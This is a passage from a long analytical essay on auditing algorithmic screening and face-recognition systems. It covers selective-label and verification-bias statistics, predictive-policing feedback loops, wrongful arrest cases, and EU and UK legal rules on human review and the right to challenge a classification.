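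Border searches have the same structure. If officers search 1,000 of 100,000 travellers and find 100 smugglers, the 10% success rate is a poor estimate of the smuggling rate among the other 99,000, because the officers picked people who seemed suspicious, partly from signs such as nervousness that no database contains. When software chooses whom to search, its scores determine which outcomes its developers see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls learning only from the selected cases the naive solution.

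Lakkaraju and colleagues propose contraction, a method that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a court randomly assigns similar defendants to two judges, one of whom releases 90 in every 100 and the other 80. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 10 that the software rates as riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss their court date than of the 80 the strict judge released, the software has chosen better than that judge. The comparison requires no guesses about people in jail, but it can't show how the software would treat the 10 whom even the lenient judge detained.

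*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* uses the ideal case of a "supremely lenient" judge, who releases nearly everyone and so leaves almost no outcome unknown. At a border, the equivalent is an officer who searches nearly everyone. Live face recognition has no equivalent, because even an officer who acts on every alert never sees the faces that score below the threshold.

Statisticians often correct for unrepresentative data by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail here, even if the data include everything the human decision-makers knew. If officers never search elderly couples, for example, the data contain no such searches to give more weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling some gaps with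 experts' judgements where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but a prejudice they all share would enter the data as fact.

### The verification-bias correction

Medical researchers began studying a version of this problem long before face recognition existed. They call it verification bias. Patients who test positive usually get a definitive examination, and those who test negative usually don't.

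Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who are scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5 cancers. Among the patients biopsied, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%.

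The statisticians Begg and Greenes devised a correction that applies the rates among checked patients to the unchecked ones. Let *N₁* and *N₀* be the numbers of people with positive and negative results, and *p₁* and *p₀* the share of true cases among those whom doctors checked in each group. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_1 p_1}{N_1 p_1 + N_0 p_0}$$

Here, the 100 abnormal scans represent about 67 cancers (100 × 50/75), and the 400 normal ones represent 50 (400 × 5/40). The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

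The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those whom doctors checked are as likely to be ill as those they didn't. If doctors chose the 40 because they had worrying symptoms, the other 360 probably have a lower rate of cancer, and 57% is too low. Police data would often violate this assumption too. When the cameras miss a wanted person, officers may still find them because someone recognised them or because they were driving badly, so that person is not necessarily typical of everyone without an alert.

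The result also depends heavily on a few cases. If doctors had found two cancers among the 40 patients instead of five, the estimate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. A good screening system misses few cases, so estimates of its recall are particularly unstable.

If nobody checks any negative results, *p₀* is unknown and the correction can't be made. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends checking a random share of them. In the paper's data, 221 of the 403 men who had three screening tests for prostate cancer tested negative on all three. Only one of the 221 had a biopsy, and he had it because a separate computer program had detected something suspicious. His result is no basis for an estimate about the other 220, because he is only one man and was chosen for being unusual.

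### When enforcement data shape the next prediction

Missing outcomes can do more damage when a system learns from its own results. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, police patrol those places, and the crimes they discover become data for the next forecast. Patrols find few crimes in places they seldom visit, so the records can appear to confirm a bad forecast.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process for drug crime in Oakland, California, using the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold forecasting software to American police. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that police records showed 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere. For comparison, Lum and Isaac used census data and a national health survey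 to estimate where drug users lived. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulated patrols found more crimes there, the algorithm recommended those places even more strongly.

Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home, and that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and used crime reports instead of arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison. The Oakland data also included reports without arrests, and residents' willingness to report crime varies between areas. These replies defend the general mechanism well, but they don't show how strong it would be for burglary, which victims often report without any patrol nearby.

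Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the mechanism with a simple model. Two areas share one police officer, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The model assumes that the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both areas, so the officer's actions on arrival are not prejudiced.

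If the two areas have equal crime rates, patrols don't settle at an equal split, because the result depends on the initial records and chance. If the model starts with one record for each area, every long-run split is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, patrols eventually spend almost all their time in the second area. At an even split, that area produces 11 new records for every 10 in the other, which attracts more patrols and widens the gap. With Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model sent it 100%.

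Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they also come from areas without patrols. With Oakland's crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area 78% of patrols if reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data, and 60% if they carry half. The second figure is off by about three percentage points, which supports PredPol's defenders. But the formula assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't, and in their simulation PredPol remained vulnerable to the loop even with many reports.

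Their remedy is to discard records of discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit each area. Suppose patrols spend 90 days in one area and 10 in another, and discover a crime on one day in ten in both. They record nine crimes in the first and one in the second. Discarding 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's leaves an average of 0.9 in each, correctly showing equal crime rates. The method loses 82% of the data in this example, and it can't correct for an area that police never visit.

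Field evidence is more favourable to the software. Each day, police in three Los Angeles divisions received patrol maps made by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between the two in the ethnic mix of arrests. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target boxes as in the analysts', but more crime occurred there too, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

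This is evidence against the claim that any such software immediately makes arrests more biased. The team included developers of the method, although random assignment limits how much their interest could affect the result. The study compared the software with human analysts, whose maps may also have been biased. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, for which the loop should be weak, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that forecasts from arrests or discretionary offences could be worse. The maps alternated daily in the same areas, so any slow distortion of the records would have affected both conditions.

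The Markup (2021) examined PredPol's actual predictions and found that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods. The company says its algorithm uses no data on race. The pattern is consistent with feedback, but it could also arise from differences in what victims report, so the predictions alone can't show how much the software added to the disparity.

This loop affects face recognition less, because a person's identity doesn't depend on how often police stop them. But every arrest can add a custody photograph, so groups that police arrest more often become easier to find in later searches.

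### Looking below the threshold

The most direct way to measure what a system misses is to check a random sample of the cases it didn't flag. In the example with a million passers-by, a small sample can rule out the worst case. If the software had missed 9,100 listed people, a random sample of 500 people without an alert would include at least one listed person about 99% of the time.

Measuring a good system takes far more work because missed people are rarer, so each takes more checks to find. Finding about ten missed people gives a usable but rough estimate. If true recall is 90%, the margin of error runs from about 83% to 95%.

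| Listed people missed | Recall | Checks needed to find about ten |
|---|---|---|
| 9,100 | 9% | 1,100 |
| 900 | 50% | 11,100 |
| 100 | 90% | 99,900 |
| 10 | 99% | 999,000 |

At five minutes per identity check, 99,900 checks would take more than 8,000 hours. Sampling mostly from near misses would be faster. If 5,000 faces scored just below the threshold and 80 of the 100 missed people were among them, checking about 625 of those faces would find ten. The police would still need to check a few faces with lower scores, because a wanted man who had turned his head might score no higher than a stranger. They would also have to keep biometric data that they now delete immediately.

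Testing with volunteers whose identities are known avoids the problem that real targets are rare. Police add the volunteers' photographs to the watchlist, ask them to walk past the cameras on an ordinary day, and count how many trigger an alert. Radiya-Dixit notes that police can calculate recall in operational use only with such a list of known people. About 400 independent passes would measure a recall of 90% to within three percentage points. Forty volunteers walking past ten times each would provide less information than 400 different people, and volunteers may face the camera more readily than someone avoiding arrest. The method also requires that volunteers can imitate the real target, as when an actor carries fake contraband through customs. It can't be used to test whether a system identifies genuine members of an armed group, because volunteers can't stand in for them.

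Neither method shows who should have been on the list. To judge that, outsiders need the criteria for inclusion, the number of people in each category and the rules for removal. Publishing these could help some wanted people guess that police are looking for them, but a force can reduce the risk by publishing categories and totals without names or planned locations. Deleting images that police should no longer hold takes more work. Forces say staff must remove each one individually because their computer systems are old.

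When nobody can check the missed cases, evaluators can still calculate bounds on recall. If the watchlist in the example had 17,000 names, about as many as London's, and each person passed at most once, the software could have missed up to 16,100 people. Its recall would be somewhere between 5% and 100%, a range so wide that it is almost useless. With only 1,200 names, recall would be at least 75%. Publishing the size of the list therefore has little downside and sometimes narrows the range considerably.

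A range is also more honest than a single estimate when officials acted on information missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for some measures. It gives a single estimate only under the assumptions that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

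Evaluators can sometimes measure an improvement without knowing the total number of missed cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some human decision-makers, chosen at random, get AI advice and others don't. At a border, officers might use the software on 50 randomly chosen days and work without it on another 50. Suppose they search 1,000 travellers in each set of days and find 50 smugglers without the software and 80 with it. Both sets of days should have had about the same number of smugglers, so officers missed about 30 fewer with the software. The comparison would fail if smugglers learned which days to avoid.

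### When checking itself does harm

Random checks are easy to justify when they place little burden on people, such as scanning a suitcase twice at an airport. Day and colleagues note that a definitive medical examination can be too invasive to give everyone. In surveillance, the check may intrude more than the original screening. A camera can scan a passer-by's face in a moment, but confirming their identity means stopping them, and checking whether someone belongs to a criminal group could mean reading their messages.

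A person in a random sample has given no particular reason for suspicion. In the example, police would have to stop nearly 100,000 people to find ten whom the software had missed, which would be hard to defend as proportionate. The opposing argument is that if nobody checks the software, the public accepts constant surveillance without knowing whether it works. Using volunteers to check face recognition resolves much of this conflict because they consent. For passenger screening, officials could review a random sample of existing booking records without questioning anyone, but they would still read innocent people's files and miss anything the records don't contain.

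An army can't find out whether its targeting software missed military sites by attacking random buildings left off the target list. Such attacks would kill people against whom there was no evidence, and the rubble might not reveal what a building had been. A lender can run this kind of test by approving a few random applicants it would normally refuse, because the worst result is usually an unpaid loan.

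To look for targets the system missed, an army can have analysts who haven't seen the scores investigate a random sample of unflagged sites. This takes drones and staff away from other work and may mean watching families at home for days. Enemy fire from an unflagged building also reveals a miss, but only where the enemy chose to fire. Wrong nominations are easier to study, because the army can fully investigate a random sample of proposed targets before deciding whether to attack any of them.

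## How a classification can be challenged

Auditing a random sample of cases estimates how often a system is wrong, but it seldom helps a particular person the system has misclassified. Someone has to object to that person's classification, whether the operator, a second reviewer or lawyer inside the organisation, or the person classified. Whoever objects needs notice of the classification, the grounds for it, time to respond, the authority to make someone reconsider, and a remedy if the objection is right.

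| | Operator | Second reviewer or lawyer | Person classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the output and knows that software produced it | Receives the case, with a note that software supplied the name | Learns that a system flagged them |
| Grounds | The images or records, with dates | The same, plus the operator's reasons | Enough of the reasons to answer them |
| Time | Before passing the case on | Before a warrant, arrest or strike | Before the action, or soon after it |
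| Authority | Can reject the output alone | Can block the action or send the case back | Can put evidence to someone able to stop the action |
| Remedy | The case goes no further | The action stops | Release, corrected records, compensation |

The person classified often has the best evidence, since they know where they were on the day, but they usually get to speak last.

### Kimberlee Williams

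In December 2019, someone posing as a customer withdrew cash from a bank branch in Montgomery County, Maryland. Eighteen months later, guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked the ID of Kimberlee Williams, who was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery, and found a Maryland warrant for her arrest. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group whose lawyers represent her, says Williams had never been to Maryland and spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Its letter to the county police is one side's account, but it quotes the bank's memo, a detective's email and the warrant application.

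| Step | Reason for doubt | Why the case continued |
|---|---|---|
| The bank names Williams to police, March 2020 | Its memo credited face recognition but left out who ran the search and which image they used | A detective wrote that he would need "a separate verification", but apparently nobody carried one out |
| Police apply for a warrant | Her record showed a job in Oklahoma and no contact with Maryland | The application didn't mention face recognition, so the magistrate couldn't question it |
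| Guards find the warrant, June 2021 | Facebook posts and relatives placed her in Oklahoma on the dates of the fraud | The guards were enforcing a warrant and had no part in judging the evidence for it |
| Montgomery County holds her for three months | Her lawyer had several alibi witnesses ready | Prosecutors dropped the case only in October, before trial |
| Prosecutors drop that case | The same alibi | Two other counties had charged her because of the same bank investigator's identification |

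The detective had notice and plenty of time, and he raised his doubt in an email fourteen months before the arrest. No one had resolved it when a colleague signed the warrant application. The doubt might have had some effect if police rules had blocked the application until someone resolved it.

By 2026, the deadline for suing had passed. The ACLU asked the county for an apology and stricter rules instead.

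### Alvi Choudhury

Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, was working at his parents' home in Southampton when Hampshire police arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* dates the arrest to 8 January 2026. Thames Valley Police had matched CCTV footage to his custody photograph and asked the Hampshire force to arrest him. According to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, he offered the officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but they held him in custody for nearly ten hours.

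Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how he spent that time waiting for Thames Valley officers to come and question him. He says that when they arrived, they compared the pictures and knew he wasn't the suspect. English law lets officers release someone on the way to the station if the grounds for arrest no longer exist. But the Hampshire officers, who could hear his alibi at the door, didn't know the case. They were acting on another force's investigation and may have felt unable to judge it.

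Thames Valley also had reasons for doubt before it requested the arrest. Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), points out in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Choudhury had no convictions, lived far from the scene and had been photographed more than four years before the crime. These facts were a good reason to make a phone call first, although they did not rule him out, since a burglar may live far from the scene.

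The force denies that the arrest was unlawful and says it rested on the investigating officers' own visual assessment. Mike Neville, a former detective who trains super-recognisers, told the New Statesman that Thames Valley has about 40 of them and consulted none. Neville has a professional interest in their use, but a skilled second reviewer who didn't know the first assessment might well have noticed what the interviewing officers noticed at once.

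Choudhury is claiming damages, but they wouldn't remove his photograph from the database. It was there only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him, and police have now taken another photograph. Thames Valley Police told him that bias in the software may have caused the later arrest, but an officer saw no need to report the case as a lesson for the organisation because a strategic review was already under way.

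### The independent-evidence test

An opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes a test that suits both cases: removing the software's suggested name from the file and asking what reliable evidence still links the person to the offence. For Williams, police had a resemblance and a 2017 arrest in Oklahoma for writing bad cheques. For Choudhury, they seem to have had only a resemblance.

If police cite a detective's own comparison of the photographs as separate evidence, its value depends on how they found the person. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the burglar to convince a detective. If a fingerprint had led police to Choudhury, the resemblance would have been strong confirmation, because it would rarely happen by chance. But the software had searched about 19 million custody images. If each showed a different person, about 190 of those people would look enough like the burglar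 to convince a detective, and the software is designed to find them. The detective's comparison therefore mostly confirms that the software found someone who looks like the burglar.

The same problem arises when a witness picks the software's candidate out of a set of photographs. The ACLU (2024) calls this a rigged lineup, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the offender.

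The test allows some evidence that police find after a match. If the name leads detectives to a man whose DNA is on the broken window, the DNA would incriminate him however they had found him. When a live alert matches someone to an arrest warrant, officers need independent proof only that this is the person named in the warrant, which a passport can often provide.

### Detroit's rules

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a shop theft. Software had suggested him as a suspect, and a shop employee who hadn't seen the theft then picked his photograph from six. He sued, and the 2024 settlement made a version of the independent-evidence test part of police rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) lets the court enforce the agreement until June 2028.

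Under the rules, a face match followed by a lineup is not enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Detectives also need independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must confirm that this evidence exists before a photo lineup takes place. Only a witness who saw the suspect in person may take part in the lineup. Two examiners and a supervisor sign off on each lead, and two commanders must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows from it.

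The rules also help anyone who later challenges a match. Detectives must attach a report on the face search to the warrant request, including a warning that a match is not an identification. They must give prosecutors the search image and disclose any changes made to it and any flaws that could make the result less reliable. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they used face recognition as evidence.

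Maryland's law is less precise. It requires "additional, independently obtained evidence", and the ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to specify that a lineup doesn't count as such evidence. The ACLU also wants Montgomery County to stop relying on searches by outsiders, because the county's current policy doesn't mention them. A strict rule for police searches would not have covered the lead from Kimberlee Williams's bank.

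Evidence on compliance in Detroit is encouraging but limited. BridgeDetroit reports that the Detroit Police Department made nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, and that only one produced a lead. The department attributes the fall to the new rules. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records no searches that violated policy between January and 5 April, but at the 2025 rate police would have made only two or three searches in that time. The count also covers improper searches, whereas the settlement is mainly about what police do with a match. The department has no figures for the arrests that followed.

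The audit required by the settlement is a better source of evidence. The department had to review every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between 2017 and August 2023, list the independent evidence in each case, and notify prosecutors where there was none. It told BridgeDetroit that it had completed the audit but didn't immediately provide a summary. Auditors elsewhere may lack the records for such a check. According to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, 40 American departments gave the Washington Post records of cases in which face recognition led to arrests, but 17 of them provided too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches.

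### Remedies in American courts

Courts are starting to apply a similar test. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit to proceed against a detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud after a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The judge also saw good reason to think that the arrest warrant would have been refused if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling doesn't decide the case, and a wrongful arrest doesn't guarantee compensation.

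Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, had less success. SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest* reports that a judge rejected her claim for compensation in August 2025 after finding that the arresting officer didn't know the face recognition was flawed. Yet in the judgment, as the ACLU quotes it, the judge accepted that a witness is likely to choose a false match in a lineup.

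Even strong evidence of innocence can take weeks to have an effect. Bloomington, Minnesota, has settled a lawsuit with Kylese Perryman, who spent five days in jail and 30 days on home monitoring. CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology* reports that Perryman had tattoos and the suspect did not, and that his suit accused the authorities of failing to drop the charges promptly when his lawyer produced clear evidence.

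Defendants also need to know the grounds for a match before they can contest it. In a Washington shooting case, a judge ordered prosecutors to disclose more about the Clearview AI software that police had used to identify the suspect, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining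 how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not.

A person flagged by a points-based screening model could be told what would have prevented the flag, such as paying by card. This kind of explanation is useless for a face match, because the equivalent would be having a different face. To show that police have the wrong person, a suspect needs the image and the date and place of the offence.

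A company can't refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. But the regulation doesn't cover police work on criminal offences. A separate directive gives people access to the data police hold about them, but not the same right to learn the logic of a decision. Countries can also restrict that access to protect investigations.

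Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if a human took part in it. This applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes remote face recognition and several police and border uses.

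However, EU or national law can make exceptions to Article 86, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The right also applies only once there is a decision, and the legal meaning of "decision" is disputed. Someone who doesn't know that software flagged them is unlikely to ask for an explanation, and an explanation after an arrest comes too late to prevent it.

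### Targets who can't object

An army can't warn someone that it is considering an attack on them and invite a reply, so others have to raise the objections that the person might have made.

A no-strike list names protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces must not attack without special authority. It works without anyone having to object at the time of an attack, but it protects only places that somebody has recorded correctly, and it does little for civilians who are elsewhere, such as in a car.

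Legal review allows a second person to challenge a classification. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most countries but not the United States, requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a legal adviser can object on the grounds that the person's status is uncertain. The protocol also requires legal advisers to be available to commanders. But an adviser normally recommends while the commander decides, so an adviser with grounds for an objection may lack the authority to stop a strike. An adviser who receives only a one-line summary may not have enough information to identify those grounds.

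Analysts in a targeting cell can also dissent. Suppose five people review a target, any of them can halt the strike, and each has a 20% chance of noticing a given mistake. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five read the same misleading summary, the chance could be close to 20%. But if each wrongly objected to 2% of valid targets, the five would together hold up about 10% of them.

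After a strike, survivors or relatives can make a claim. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, according to Shabibi, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home. Maven detected their vehicle, which American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed both friends and tore off Barakat's right arm.

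The American military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by Katrina Manson, so Barakat could not have questioned it when he made his claim. The published account doesn't establish that Maven labelled the vehicle hostile. Maven may have correctly detected a vehicle that people then misjudged. An investigator could determine whether the error was Maven's or theirs only with the video, the software's output and the commander's reasons.

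Even a successful claim might have brought Barakat little. American law excludes combat damage from the ordinary compensation scheme for foreigners, and the military can choose whether to make a condolence payment.

### The case against wider disclosure

Governments have good reasons to keep some grounds for a classification secret. A smuggler who learns that cash payments raise a screening score can pay by card, and disclosing an intelligence report can endanger an informant. Challenges also take time, during which a suspect may escape or an armed group may move its weapons.

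Authorities can avoid some of these problems by disclosing different things at different times. In *Ligue des droits humains*, its 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand the screening well enough to decide whether to go to court. Authorities need not reveal the screening criteria at that point. If the case reaches a court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at risk.

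When state security prevents a person from seeing the evidence against them, a security-cleared advocate can act for them. Britain uses these special advocates in some immigration and national security cases. They see the secret evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing, but once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss it with the person without permission. This seriously limits their ability to challenge the evidence, because they may not know, for example, that a journey that looks suspicious was a visit to a dying parent.

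A short summary of the accusation can help a person challenge a classification. Choudhury needed only the date and place of the burglary to offer his alibi, and those facts revealed no source and nothing about how the software works. Delay is also a weak reason to withhold such a summary in a case like his, since checking a record of work meetings would probably have taken less time than the ten hours he was held.

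The argument that challenges take too long is much stronger in a raid, when a commander may have only seconds to decide whether a vehicle is a threat. For a building that has been on a target list for months, an army has time to appoint a cleared lawyer or analyst to argue that it is civilian. Such an advocate could also represent survivors like Barakat after a strike, and see the video and logs that the military withholds from them.

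## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

People usually have stronger legal rights against a decision than against a piece of advice, so an organisation can gain by calling its software advisory. Courts and legislators distinguish between the two in different ways. Some consider how much influence the software has, and others consider how carefully people review its output. The rules on weapons mostly depend on whether a person approved the attack.

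### When a score is already a decision

The broadest test comes from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A woman the Court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data the agency held, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

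Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. SCHUFA argued that the ban didn't apply to its work because the bank made the final decision.

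The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court also wanted to close a gap. If the score were only preparation for a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain it, and the bank generally wouldn't know enough to do so.

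This is close to a test of whether a score is decisive in practice, but the Court gave no percentage for "strongly". As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. That description doesn't fully establish that the score influenced lenders, because a bank that examined every applicant's income and debts itself might have refused most of the same people. To use the test against a screening system, a claimant would ideally show what officials would have done without the score.

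The test would also be hard to meet where reviewers often disagree with the software, as EU officials do when they discard most of the hits in passenger screening. The test is an interpretation of the GDPR, not of the separate directive on police data, which has a similar ban on solely automated decisions.

### Rules for the people who review passengers

The Court had already considered human review in *Ligue des droits humains*, its 2022 judgment on airline passenger records. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that the EU directive on those records requires a person to review every match. The judgment specified what that review must involve.

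According to a second commentary, on Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court acknowledged a fairly substantial number of false positives and held that the system's suitability essentially depends on the human check working properly. Countries must therefore give reviewers clear and precise rules, to prevent discrimination and stop false matches from reaching the police. Reviewers must document their work. The criteria must be objective, so that officials judge whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, not just whether the passenger seems suspicious.

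The two judgments can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same office. Officials who reject 80% of hits on a hunch don't draw strongly on the software, but they would fail the passenger-records test because they apply no objective criteria.

The Court also ruled against self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights, as quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. It reasoned that the opacity of such systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which would deprive passengers of an effective remedy.

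It is less clear whether a country could use a model that developers train on past records, freeze and submit for approval. Such a model doesn't modify itself, so it seems to fall outside the ban. But a frozen neural network can be as opaque as one that keeps learning, so the Court's concern about remedies still applies.

### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training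 and authority.

Most of these duties make careful review possible but don't ensure it. Police officers could have a clear display, a working reject button and training on automation bias, and still accept every match. Hua's face-matching experiment showed that awareness of error isn't enough.

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces in a crowd). Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows the two to come from different organisations and accepts automatic log entries as a record of their checks. The word "separately" doesn't clearly prevent the second person from knowing the first one's answer, although knowing it makes the second check much less useful.

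The two-person rule also has a large exception: it doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The best argument for the exception is that a wanted person may walk away while officers look for a second reviewer, but this is a weak argument for searches of old CCTV footage, where a few more minutes rarely matter. If countries use the exception widely, the rule will not apply in many of the cases where a mistake leads to detention.

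Article 26(10) covers retrospective searches for a suspect or convicted person. Police need approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They don't need approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the offence, which is how police most often use these searches. A search in a burglary case like the one that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest would probably fall within this exception in an EU country.

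Even then, police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the search result. The word "solely" is hard to apply, because a detective who glances at two photographs has added something to the software's output, though perhaps very little.

The Act also exempts some advisory tools from the high-risk rules. A system used in a listed field isn't high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. The exemption resembles the argument SCHUFA lost, but it never applies to a system that profiles people, so a supplier couldn't rely on it for a program that scores travellers.

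The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, says the 2026 amendments moved the start date for biometrics, migration and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, these dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. Systems already on the market can also get a grace period, so some police software may avoid the duties for longer.

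### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 clarifies the word "solely" by defining a solely automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement. A decision therefore still counts as solely automated if an official approves it without reading the case. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful human involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

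The Act doesn't specify how long a review must take or what the reviewer must see. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement are meaningful, and until they do, regulators and courts will have to decide the hard cases. European data protection authorities partly addressed the question in guidelines from 2018, which say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each case could have that authority and competence, but the oversight would arguably still be a token gesture.

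The Act also makes automation easier by letting organisations take significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, provided they offer safeguards such as notice and a chance to contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including the biometric data used in face recognition. Parallel rules let police withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision.

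These rules cover only decisions with significant effects. An arrest clearly qualifies, but it's harder to say whether a short conversation after a face recognition alert does.

### Shaun Thompson and the London judgment

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past police cameras near London Bridge, and police stopped him because software had wrongly matched him with his brother. Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. His brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

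Holgate and Farbey (2026) write in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judgment on Thompson's later challenge, that the officers doubted he was the man on the watchlist. The officers still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. They let him go after checking police records about his brother and seeing a picture of his passport on his phone.

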